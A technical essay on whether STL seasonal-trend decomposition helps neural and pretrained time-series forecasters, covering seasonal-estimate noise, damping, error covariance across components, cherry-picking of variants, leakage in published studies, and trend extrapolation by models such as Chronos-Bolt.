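Suppose a forecaster knows the level of a monthly series, and each December's sales are that level plus a fixed seasonal amount plus independent noise $z_j$ with variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ past Decembers, the forecaster estimates the seasonal amount as their average distance from the level. The estimate is wrong by $\bar z$, the average of the $n$ noise values, which has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Subtracting the season therefore leaves $z_j - \bar z$ in the training data. Each $z_j$ is also part of the average, so the two have a covariance of $\sigma^2/n$:

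$$\text{Var}(z_j - \bar z) = \sigma^2 - \frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The next December is not in the average, so its covariance with $\bar z$ is zero:

$$\text{Var}(z_{n+1} - \bar z) = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With four cycles, the network trains on noise with variance $0.75\sigma^2$ but forecasts a month whose noise has variance $1.25\sigma^2$, two thirds higher.

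Subtracting the average also creates a pattern that the sales never had. The four deseasonalised Decembers must sum to zero, so when one is high, the others tend to be low. If one December is 30 units above the average, the expected value of each of the others is 10 units below it. A network with a fifteen-month window can learn this rule, which lowers the training error variance from $0.75\sigma^2$ to $0.67\sigma^2$. The next December's noise is unrelated to earlier noise, so applying the rule there raises the error variance from $1.25\sigma^2$ to $1.33\sigma^2$. The squared error on new data is then twice the squared error in training, even though the average was calculated without test data.

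A short seasonal window widens the gap. Each December's own noise has more weight in its seasonal value, so less of that noise remains in the training data. The last seasonal value, which the forecaster repeats into the future, also depends on fewer Decembers. The table gives both variances as multiples of $\sigma^2$. The rows for windows of 7 and 13 use only the loess weights and assume a long series with the training years in the middle.

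| Seasonal estimate | Noise in training | Noise in the next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| "Periodic", 2 cycles | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| "Periodic", 4 cycles | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| "Periodic", 10 cycles | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Window of 13, R defaults | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| Window of 7, R defaults | 0.66 | 1.21 |
| Window of 7, Python defaults | 0.66 | 1.59 |

With a seasonal window of 7 and Python's defaults, the last seasonal value is as noisy as an average of 1.7 Decembers, however long the series is. According to the textbook section *STL decomposition*, a window of 13 is usually a good balance between overfitting the season and letting it change.

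The LSTM-MSNet experiments provide a partial check, because Bandara and colleagues removed the season using MSTL with both a seasonal window of 7 and a "periodic" one. The window of 7 gave a higher mean sMAPE on three of the four datasets, by 2, 11 and 31 percent. On the hourly household data, its sMAPE was 9 percent lower. Those series span two years, long enough for household routines to change, and a fixed season cannot follow such changes.

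### Damping the season

Noise also exaggerates the season. The variance of the estimated seasonal values across the twelve months is roughly the true variance plus $\sigma^2/n$. Suppose the true season is weak, with variance $0.25\sigma^2$, and there are four cycles of data ($n = 4$). The estimated season then has variance $0.5\sigma^2$, twice the true figure. Subtracting the estimated season and adding it back in full adds $0.25\sigma^2$ to the forecast error variance. Ignoring the season adds the same amount, while using half of the estimate adds only $0.125\sigma^2$.

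Statisticians call this shrinking or damping the seasonal factors. Miller and Williams (2004) tested it with X-12-ARIMA, a seasonal adjustment program used by statistical agencies. In simulations of 90 kinds of monthly series, the program consistently overestimated the seasonal variation by about as much as theory predicts. Damping cut the estimation error by up to 79 percent and helped most when the noise was large relative to the seasonal variation. On the 1,428 monthly series of M3, it lowered the average percentage error of the forecasts by 1.4 to 4.9 percent, depending on the horizon, and improved the forecasts for 59 to 65 percent of the series.

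The right amount of damping is harder to find. Armstrong's *Damped Seasonality Factors* reports a pilot study in which he and Fred Collopy set the damping by the amount of data and experts' expectations, which cut the error by more than 6 percent. Miller and Williams found no improvement when they applied the rule using only the number of years of data, so the experts' knowledge probably produced the gain. Armstrong also suggests pulling a series' seasonal factors towards those of similar series, such as a brand's factors towards those of its product class. Williams (2007), in *Seasonality Shrinkage Procedures for Small Samples*, recommends damping whenever the series is short.

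A pipeline that removes the season with STL adds the same kind of noisy estimate back to its forecast, so damping that estimate should help there too. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and these studies do not test it with an LSTM.

### Errors add up across component networks

Forecasting each component with its own network multiplies the number of weights. An LSTM with 20 units that reads one value a month and forecasts twelve months has 2,012 weights. Three of them have 6,036, but each network still has 34 overlapping training pairs from the toy shop's sixty months. Stopping the training early and penalising large weights can reduce some of the overfitting, but the forecaster has three networks to tune.

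The combined forecast's error is the sum of the errors $e_T$, $e_S$ and $e_R$ for trend, season and remainder. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(e_T) + \text{Var}(e_S) + \text{Var}(e_R) + 2\,\text{Cov}(e_T, e_S) + 2\,\text{Cov}(e_T, e_R) + 2\,\text{Cov}(e_S, e_R)$$

Separate training reduces the first three terms and ignores the covariances, which can be large because the components come from the same observations. Suppose an unforeseeable promotion lifts a month's sales by 30 units, and a later decomposition assigns 3 of them to the trend, 9 to the season and 18 to the remainder, roughly what STL does with a seasonal window of 7. The three networks forecast too low by these amounts. Their squared errors are 9, 81 and 324, which sum to 414, while the squared error of the sales forecast is 900. The covariance terms make up the other 486. A paper may therefore report small errors for each component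 even though the combined forecast has a much larger error.

The component errors can also have negative covariance. If STL moves 5 units from the trend to the remainder, the trend forecast is 5 too high and the remainder forecast 5 too low, and the two errors cancel. A large error on a single component is therefore not necessarily a problem.

Random starting weights add further error, and here the covariances are close to zero because each network starts independently. If each network's forecast varies by 2 units from one training run to another, the combined forecast varies by about 3.5 units. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but each run requires training three networks.

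### A first stage that leaves only noise

Training a network on another model's errors has a related problem. Suppose exponential smoothing has captured everything predictable in the toy shop's sixty months, so its one-step errors are pure noise and the best correction is zero. A linear model then learns to predict each error from the previous fifteen, with 45 training examples for its fifteen weights. Least squares fits noise in proportion to the number of weights, so the squared training error falls by about 15/45, or a third. On new data, the correction raises the squared error by at least a third. An LSTM with 2,012 weights can fit far more noise.

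This may be one reason the M4 entry of Bandara and colleagues, the LSTM trained on the errors of exponential smoothing and TBATS, performed poorly. They attributed this to a first stage so strong that it left the network little to learn. But a well-trained network should then output values near zero, making the combined forecast about as good as the first stage. It would be worse only if the network also fit noise, or if the errors it trained on differed from those it had to correct.

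Bandara and colleagues sensibly recommend trying different first stages, but each additional one increases the chance of picking one that does well by luck.

### The best of many equal variants

A forecaster who builds a two-stage pipeline must choose, among other things, the decomposition method, the seasonal and trend windows, the length of the input window and the type of network for each component. Suppose the forecaster tries four decompositions with five input windows each and reports the version with the lowest test error. If all twenty versions are, in the long run, exactly as accurate as the network on raw data, the raw network will have the lowest test error only once in 21 times. Some decomposed version will beat it in the other 95 percent or so of cases.

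The apparent gain depends on how much the candidates differ by chance. The table assumes that errors are normally distributed, independent from month to month, and correlated at 0.95 between any two candidates, because similar networks tend to forecast the same months badly. The gain is the average amount by which the best variant's mean absolute error falls below the raw network's.

| Equal variants tried | Chance that the best one beats the raw network | Apparent gain, 12 test months | Apparent gain, 120 test months |
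|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 83% | 9% | 3% |
| 20 | 95% | 14% | 4% |
| 100 | 99% | 19% | 6% |

The real gains from causal decomposition in the previous section were between 3 and 11 percent. On a single test year, a forecaster could get an apparent improvement of that size by trying five to ten variants that don't improve accuracy.

Random starting weights are enough to create such variants. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports results for one Transformer trained five times from different random starting weights. On the electricity dataset ETTh1, with a 720-hour horizon, the mean squared error was 0.468 with a standard deviation of 0.013. The best of twenty runs would have an expected error of about 0.444, which is 5 percent lower without any change to the model. The standard deviation was only 0.004 at a 96-hour horizon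 and at most 0.001 on the weather data, so the spread has to be measured on each dataset.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with decomposition pipelines, because papers rarely list the variants their developers discarded, but there is better evidence for forecasting models in general. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen methods on thirteen datasets and examined how the rankings change when a researcher reports only some of the datasets. A researcher free to choose four datasets, about as many as most studies use, could present 46 percent of the methods as the best and 77 percent as among the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40 percent.

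Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained more than 3,500 networks to compare five recent forecasting models on 14 datasets. The papers that introduced three of the five, PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer, had each reported that its model had the lowest squared error in more than 80 percent of comparisons. When all five models got the same search for settings, their average ranks were between 2.93 and 3.21; in a perfect tie, all would average 3. On a subset of six datasets, three different models won depending on which forecast horizon was left out. Brigato et al. (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, extended the work to eight models and about 5,000 networks and again found no consistent winner.

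Even this careful study reports a result that chance could explain. Brigato and colleagues built a sixth model, a modified version of one of the five, to show that a researcher can still demonstrate a real improvement. A test of all six models found no overall difference (p = 0.95). They then compared the models in pairs and found one significant result, that the new model beat its predecessor 11 times out of 14 (p = 0.05). Six models form fifteen pairs, so at that threshold chance alone would produce nearly one such result on average. Hewamalage and colleagues advise correcting for the number of comparisons, and this result would not survive the correction.

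LSTM-MSNet is more open than most studies because it reports results for all its variants. On the half-hourly household data, the mean sMAPE values of the three best variants are within 0.3 percent of each other, and the tests found no significant difference between them. One of the three removes the season, and the other two supply it as an input. Ranked by MASE instead, the variant that removes the season comes first. Picking one winner from this table would imply a difference that the tests did not find.

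### A fair test

A fair test of STL trains the same network on four versions of the data:

- the raw series
- the raw series with calendar inputs
- the series deseasonalised by classical decomposition
- the series deseasonalised by STL

The calendar version shows whether the network only lacked information about the date. The classical version shows whether STL's loess smoothing adds anything to a simple monthly average. The seasonal naive forecast and exponential smoothing belong in the comparison too. The forecaster then follows the same steps for every version:

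1. Choose the main error measure and the comparisons of interest before looking at any result.
2. At each forecast origin, decompose only the data up to that origin, and keep the validation block out of the decomposition when choosing settings.
3. Normalise the windows in the same way.
4. Give every version the same number of search trials, including a search over the length of the input window.
5. Train the chosen settings from about ten seeds and report the average and the spread instead of the best run.
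6. Repeat this at many origins, and compare the versions origin by origin on the original scale of the data.

Tuning only the STL version of a model could produce its whole advantage over the raw version. When Brigato and colleagues tuned the settings of DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, its error on one weather forecasting task fell by 15 percent, more than any causal decomposition in the previous section achieved. The input window needs to be tuned separately for each version because a raw series may need a longer one, as the cash-machine data showed. Most comparisons fix the window at 96 steps for every model, according to *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025).

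Testing from many forecast origins matters because model rankings can change within weeks. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) scores twelve forecasters on new data as they arrive, and first place moved among four pretrained models over four consecutive weekly snapshots. The origins should be at least one horizon apart, since the same unexpected events affect forecasts for overlapping months, which therefore provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

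Under the assumptions behind the table of equal variants, the difference between two equally accurate networks over one test year varies by about 11 percent of their average error. The forecaster therefore needs about fifty independent test years for a true gain of 3 percent to reach two standard errors, and about eighteen for a gain of 5 percent. The toy shop has five years of data in total, so its own sales cannot settle whether STL helps its network. A collection of similar shops could, but those shops share holidays and recessions, so fifty shops over one year contain less information than fifty separate years. With thousands of series, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, even tiny differences become statistically significant, so the forecaster also has to ask whether the gain is large enough to matter.

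## Do networks with built-in decomposition, and pretrained forecasters, still gain from STL?

Since 2021, many forecasting networks have decomposed the series inside the model, using a much simpler method than STL. Pretrained forecasters predict a new series without decomposing it or training on it. STL can still help a network whose input window is too short to show a full cycle. The best-documented weakness of pretrained forecasters is the trend, which STL separates from the season but does not forecast.

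### A moving average inside the window

Autoformer, a 2021 Transformer, introduced built-in decomposition. Its decomposition block runs a moving average along the input window and treats the result as the trend. It treats the rest as the "seasonal" part, although this also contains what STL would put in the remainder. The block needs no seasonal period and doesn't estimate a repeating pattern. Autoformer applies it repeatedly between its layers. DLinear, from 2022, applies it once, forecasts each part with its own linear layer and adds the forecasts.

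If $x$ is the window and $M$ the matrix that replaces each value with the average of its neighbours, the two parts are

$$x^{\text{trend}} = Mx, \qquad x^{\text{rest}} = x - Mx$$

Values at the ends of the window lack neighbours on one side, so the block pads the window, usually with copies of the first and last values. With this padding and a three-step average, a window of 10, 12 and 17 has a trend of 10.67, 13 and 15.33 and a remainder of −0.67, −1 and 1.67.

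The 13 depends on the 17 that follows it, as it did in the leaking pipeline. Here the 17 is harmless because it lies inside the window, before the forecast origin. Training and test windows also go through the same calculation, so their components match. The built-in decomposition is in effect window decomposition with a moving average instead of STL, and it takes almost no computing time.

The padding causes its own end effect. With a 25-step average, the last observation is counted 13 times, once for itself and twelve times as padding, so it carries 52 percent of the weight in the last trend value, compared with 4 percent for an observation in mid-window.

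### Two linear layers make one

DLinear multiplies the trend by one matrix of weights, $W_1$, and the rest by another, $W_2$. With $I$ as the matrix that leaves a window unchanged, its forecast is

$$\hat y = W_1 Mx + W_2(x - Mx) = \big(W_1 M + W_2(I - M)\big)\,x = Wx$$

The bracket is a fixed matrix, so the whole model is one linear map of the raw window. DLinear can also represent any such map by setting $W_1 = W_2 = W$. DLinear and a single linear layer can therefore make exactly the same forecasts, although DLinear has twice as many weights (18,432 instead of 9,216 for a window and a horizon of 96 steps).

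Suppose DLinear forecasts the next value in the example as the last trend value plus half of the last deviation from it, which is 15.33 + 0.83 = 16.17. A single linear layer gets the same forecast by weighting the 12 by 1/6 and the 17 by 5/6.

Any gain must therefore come from training. If training continued until the squared error could fall no further, and the data determined the weights uniquely, both versions would end with the same forecasts. Forecasters usually stop earlier, and the split changes the path. Let $G$ be the gradient of the error with respect to $W$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent changes a single layer by $-\eta G$. In DLinear, the same step changes the combined map by

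$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G\,\big(M^\top M + (I-M)^\top (I-M)\big)$$

If the moving average shrinks a cycle to a fraction $m$ of its size, then away from the ends of the window DLinear learns that cycle at $m^2 + (1-m)^2$ times the speed of a single layer. For hourly data and a 25-step average, $m$ is −0.04 for the daily cycle and 0.96 for the weekly one, so DLinear learns them at 1.08 and 0.93 times the single layer's speed. The largest slowdown, to half speed, affects cycles of about 41 hours, which few hourly series contain. These numbers are only a guide because most implementations train with Adam, which rescales every step, but they give little reason to expect a large gain.

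In the available comparison, adding a moving-average split to RLinear, a linear model that normalises each window, reduced its error by at most 2 percent. Gao, Ni and colleagues (2025) report the results in *A Multi-scale Representation Learning Framework for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. Averaged over four horizons, the MSE was 0.407 with the split and 0.414 without it on ETTm1, a set of electricity transformer readings, 0.268 against 0.272 on weather data, and 0.215 against 0.219 on electricity use. On ETTm2, a second set of transformer readings, both versions scored 0.286. Gaps this small could come from different training settings.

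The argument no longer holds once one branch is non-linear. Gao and colleagues replaced DLinear's trend layer with a small non-linear network, which improved its accuracy by 6.3 percent on average. They did not include a comparison with the same network on an undecomposed window, so the gain could come from the non-linearity alone.

### What the window leaves out

A decomposition block inside the network can only use the values in the input window. Many benchmarks use a window of 96 steps, which is four days of hourly data. Suppose a network forecasts a building's electricity use from such windows. One window runs from Monday to Thursday and another from Tuesday to Friday, so both show four working days. The next day is a Friday for the first window and a Saturday for the second. If working days look alike, the network can't tell the two windows apart, with or without a decomposition block,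 so it has to forecast a compromise between a working day and a weekend day for both.

STL fitted on all the data up to the forecast origin does not have this limit. With a period of 168 hours, its seasonal component contains the low Saturdays of earlier weeks, and the forecaster adds that component back to the output. Calendar inputs supply the same information, as they did for the linear model that Zeng and colleagues tested on traffic data.

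A longer window reduces this advantage, as it did for the LSTMs on the cash-machine data. But even a window of 720 hours, which contains four full weeks, covers only a twelfth of a year, so STL could still add a yearly cycle in hourly data if the history covers enough years. The estimate of that cycle was noisy for the hourly household series, which covered only two years.

### How much the built-in split contributes

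Three ablations from 2026 compare models with built-in decomposition to copies in which that part is missing or different. All three report gains from the decomposition, but none of them uses STL.

Panta, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Seasonal Trend Decomposition for Enhanced Time Series Forecasting*, rebuilt four existing models around the moving-average split. They gave the trend to a small network that normalises each window and later restores its level and scale, and the rest to the original model with its normalisation switched off. On four benchmark datasets, MSE fell by 7 percent for iTransformer (a Transformer that relates whole series to each other), 10 percent for the convolutional network TimesNet, 14 percent for PatchTST and 16 percent for DLinear.

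These figures combine the effects of the split, the new trend network and the change in normalisation. On the electricity data, the rebuilt PatchTST and the rebuilt DLinear had identical errors to three decimals at all four horizons. A Transformer and a linear layer are unlikely to agree so closely unless the trend network, which they now share, accounts for most of their accuracy. On river levels in Louisiana, though, rebuilding PatchTST raised its error by 4 to 9 percent at the three longer horizons.

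Panta and colleagues then replaced the moving average with two splits that are more elaborate. One blends several moving averages of different widths, with weights that depend on the data. The other uses a Fourier transform and treats the strongest frequencies as the seasonal part. The table shows the MSE averaged over the four horizons for the rebuilt iTransformer and a version in which a small three-layer network forecasts both parts.

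| Data | Model for the rest | Moving average | Several averages | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | iTransformer | 0.242 | 0.243 | 0.245 |
| Weather | Small network | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| River levels | iTransformer | 0.317 | 0.314 | 0.319 |
| River levels | Small network | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.304 |
| ETTh2 | iTransformer | 0.373 | 0.369 | 0.741 |
| ETTh2 | Small network | 0.345 | 0.344 | 0.397 |

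The blended averages were at most 3 percent better than the plain average. The Fourier split was sometimes slightly better, but it doubled iTransformer's error on ETTh2, a dataset of hourly readings from electrical transformers. Panta and colleagues conclude that a simple moving average is enough. Their result covers splits that use the same 96 values, so it is weak evidence about a decomposition that draws on months of earlier data.

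*Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (Patil, Fenn and Xu, 2026) describes a network that learns its smoothing weights during training. The network uses a chain of filters to split a 720-step window into a trend, a slow and a fast seasonal part, and a remainder. It places each part in a hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The trend should end up near the centre and the remainder near the edge.

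They compared this network with a version that receives the raw window, on three datasets and four horizons. The version with decomposition was more accurate every time. For the variant that forecasts all steps at once, the MSE was 3.5 to 8.3 percent lower on two sets of air-quality data, with the largest gains at the longest horizon. On weather data it was 22.9 percent lower at 96 steps and 9.0 percent lower at 720.

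The rest of this network depends on having several components, so removing the decomposition also removes the separate encoders and the ordering by distance. That makes the reduced version a weak baseline. On weather, its average MSE was 0.252, against 0.218 for the full network, a 13 percent gain from decomposition. Measured against PatchTST, which has no trend-season split and scored 0.223 with the same window length, the gain is 2 percent. On the air-quality data, the full network's lead over PatchTST was larger, at 5 and 7 percent.

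The largest average gain comes from an industrial forecaster with a very short window. Zhao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *PPDL*, predict how many new users of a short-video app are still active on each day of their first year, given only the first 30 days. They fit the trend with a Weibull curve, a formula for decay that slows down and levels off:

$$T(t) = f + (1-f)\,\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{k}\right)$$

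Here $t$ is the number of days since the user joined, $f$ is the share of users who stay for good, and $\lambda$ and $k$ set the speed and shape of the decay. One network adjusts the three parameters for each series, and a second forecasts the remainder. Adding this split to TSMixer, a network of simple non-linear layers, lowered the error in cumulative retention from 5.7 to 4.0 percent for the largest app, from 5.9 to 5.1 percent for the next and from 8.4 to 7.2 percent for the smallest, an average relative reduction of 19 percent.

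The gain probably comes from the formula, which specifies how the curve continues after day 30. With $f = 0.1$, $\lambda = 10$ and $k = 0.5$, for example, 26 percent of users remain on day 30 and 10 percent after a year. A straight line continuing the day-30 slope would reach zero about eight weeks after day 30. STL could smooth the same 30 days, but it has no formula for the other 335. The experiment is good evidence for using a trend model that fits the problem, which is a different tool from STL.

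### MSTL components and a linear layer

A 2023 study paired a more elaborate decomposition, MSTL, with a much simpler network that forecast each component with a single linear layer and added up the results. The model's average MSE on public benchmarks was about 43 percent lower than the next-best model's, and its mean absolute error was 24 percent lower. The competitors included DLinear, Autoformer and two other Transformers.

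This gain must come from data outside the input window, which could be earlier cycles or future values. Without robust weights, every step of STL is a weighted sum of observations, and MSTL only repeats those steps. If MSTL ran inside the window, the decomposition and the linear layers would again combine into one linear map of that window, which could not beat a well-trained linear layer by a wide margin.

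The study split each dataset into training, validation and test blocks and then ran MSTL on each block separately to prevent leakage. This keeps data from passing between blocks, but the test components still depend on the values the model has to forecast. Leakage may therefore account for much of the reported gain, and the results do not separate it from the legitimate contribution of earlier cycles. The study also reports a significance test, but the test cannot detect this problem because it takes the forecasts as given.

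Leakage probably also explains the gains in *Variational Mode Decomposition and Linear Embeddings Are What You Need* (Putra, Fatyanosa and Yudistira, 2024), which splits series with VMD and forecasts each component with a linear or recurrent model. Across four datasets with several variables, DLinear's average root mean square error fell from 1.273 to 0.019. The paper describes normalising the dataset, decomposing it and then forecasting the components, with no step that limits VMD to past data. The starting error was also poor, since always predicting the average gives an error of roughly 1 on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

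### Where pretrained forecasters stand

*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) describes the main pretrained forecasters. Chronos-2 is a Transformer with 120 million weights that reads the history in short segments. TimesFM 2.5 belongs to a family of Transformers that predict each segment from the ones before it. TiRex has 35 million weights and uses an extended form of the LSTM. Some of Chronos-2's training data is artificial, including series built by combining a trend, a season and irregular movements, so its training has already covered the structure that STL extracts.

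*Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (Dai, Bader and Gysi, 2026) ran Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex on twenty benchmark datasets to check that its software library reproduces the original programs. In the original versions, MASE was lower than the seasonal naive forecast's by 40 percent for Chronos-2, 32 percent for TimesFM 2.5 and 31 percent for TiRex. One of the datasets had been part of TimesFM's training data. The check included no models fitted to the individual series, so it does not show how much of this improvement a well-chosen classical method would also achieve.

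Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, makes that comparison for two small, older Chronos models. The test used 36 series from 19 datasets, with eight forecast origins in each. The classical methods refitted their parameters at every origin, while the Chronos models received no training on the series. Chronos-Bolt had a mean MASE of 1.187, a statistically significant improvement over each of Theta (1.337), the seasonal naive forecast (1.439) and ETS (1.656).

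Cherif then split the series at the median trend strength, measured with STL. On the weakly trended half, Chronos-Bolt had a MASE of 0.982 and ETS 1.671. On the strongly trended half, the figures were 1.393 and 1.641, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.181). The pretrained model won on 78 percent of the weakly trended series and 44 percent of the others. Cherif recommends a classical model for strongly trended series and a pretrained one otherwise.

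The evidence for this rule is thin. With 18 series in each half, the percentages correspond to 14 wins and 8, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Eighteen series are also too few to confirm an error 15 percent below that of ETS, but that does not make the result a tie. Cherif also tested an automatic switch between models, holding out one dataset at a time, and it did not beat using Chronos for everything.

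The results for individual datasets suggest another explanation. The table first lists the monthly and quarterly datasets with a yearly season, then four datasets with readings at least every half hour.

| Dataset | Trend strength | ETS | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | 0.996 | 0.685 | 0.688 |
| Milk production | 0.994 | 0.458 | 0.744 |
| Australian beer | 0.977 | 1.225 | 1.442 |
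| Ice cream and heaters | 0.869 | 1.719 | 1.797 |
| Woollen yarn | 0.867 | 0.919 | 1.175 |
| Wine | 0.547 | 1.204 | 1.443 |
| Zurich electricity | 0.928 | 1.565 | 0.214 |
| Weather | 0.895 | 0.540 | 0.331 |
| Half-hourly electricity demand | 0.597 | 5.666 | 0.284 |
| ETTm1 | 0.286 | 0.792 | 0.683 |

ETS was more accurate on all six monthly and quarterly datasets, including wine, whose trend is fairly weak. Chronos-Bolt was more accurate on the four measured more frequently, including two with strong trends. Long, frequently measured series give a pretrained model hundreds of cycles, and several of them have both a daily and a weekly season, which a standard ETS model cannot represent. Trend strength may partly be a proxy for these differences between the datasets. A small shop's monthly sales resemble the six datasets where ETS was more accurate.

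### The trend is the weak spot

Cherif also measured how well the models continue a trend, using simulated series whose true course is known. The measure is the slope of the 24-step forecast divided by the true slope, so 1 means the slopes match and 0 means the forecast is flat.

| True trend | ETS | Theta | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.019 | 0.655 | 0.796 |
| Levels off | 1.341 | 1.161 | 0.485 |
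| Exponential | 0.982 | 0.670 | 0.359 |

Chronos-Bolt forecast too little growth in every case. The toy shop's level rises by 25 a year and would reach 250 two years after the fifth December. A model that followed 0.796 of the slope would forecast a level of about 240, and sales of 360 instead of 375 for that December. With an exponential trend that doubles the level from 100 to 200 over the horizon, a model with a ratio of 0.359 would forecast only about 136.

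This caution helps when there is no real trend. On trendless simulated series, Chronos-Bolt came closest to the true values, while ETS continued slopes that were only noise.

A study of a TimesFM model points the same way. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, measured how much each STL component of the input contributes to a forecast. If $f(x)$ is the forecast for one future step and $T_i$ the trend value at time $i$, the trend's contribution is

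$$A_T = \sum_i T_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha$$

The integral averages the forecast's sensitivity to the $i$-th observation as the whole input grows from zero to its actual size. The formula for the season and the remainder is the same, with their own values in place of $T_i$. The three contributions add up to the difference between the actual forecast and the forecast for an input of zeros.

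Kechris and colleagues applied this to a series with an exponential trend and a season. The forecast was off by 0.2 units one step ahead and by 2.14 further ahead. Most of the larger error came from the trend, whose contribution was 21 percent off, compared with 5.1 percent for the seasonal contribution. This is a single series with the kind of trend that Chronos-Bolt also handled worst, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

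If a model's seasonal forecast is already nearly right, subtracting the season with STL and adding it back can improve the forecast very little. A forecaster could also subtract STL's trend and add a straight-line continuation of it to the model's output. A simple rule would then set the slope, as in Malla and Hu's simulations, and such a rule hurt ETS on trendless series. Taking logarithms is a milder remedy for exponential growth, because it turns the curve into a straight line. Chronos-Bolt followed straight lines more than twice as well as exponential curves, though Cherif did not try logarithms.

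### Raw or deseasonalised input

Cherif, Kechris and colleagues and Kreusel and colleagues gave the pretrained forecasters series with the season still in them. Their results don't show whether deseasonalising the input would improve the forecasts, so the argument has to rest on what STL could add.

STL can give a model new information only when the history is longer than the model's input. Otherwise, it just presents the same data differently. The inputs in the test by Kreusel and colleagues fell just short of a year, so a yearly component estimated from several years of hourly data would be new information. The user could give the model that component as an input, like the seasonal profile in that test, instead of subtracting it from the series.

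Subtracting the season also removes information. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, warn that preprocessing can discard what a flexible model needs. Their example is a model that receives only the changes in several economic series and so cannot use the tendency of their levels to return to a common path. In the toy shop example, the deseasonalised input no longer shows which month is December, so if December sales are more erratic than those of other months, the model cannot widen its range of likely outcomes for that month.

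Fine-tuning the model on the user's own data is another way to adapt it to an unusual season. Laglil and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently improved accuracy over using the same models without it. Fine-tuning needs a collection of series large enough to hold some back for testing, whereas comparing raw with deseasonalised input takes two forecasting runs and no training.
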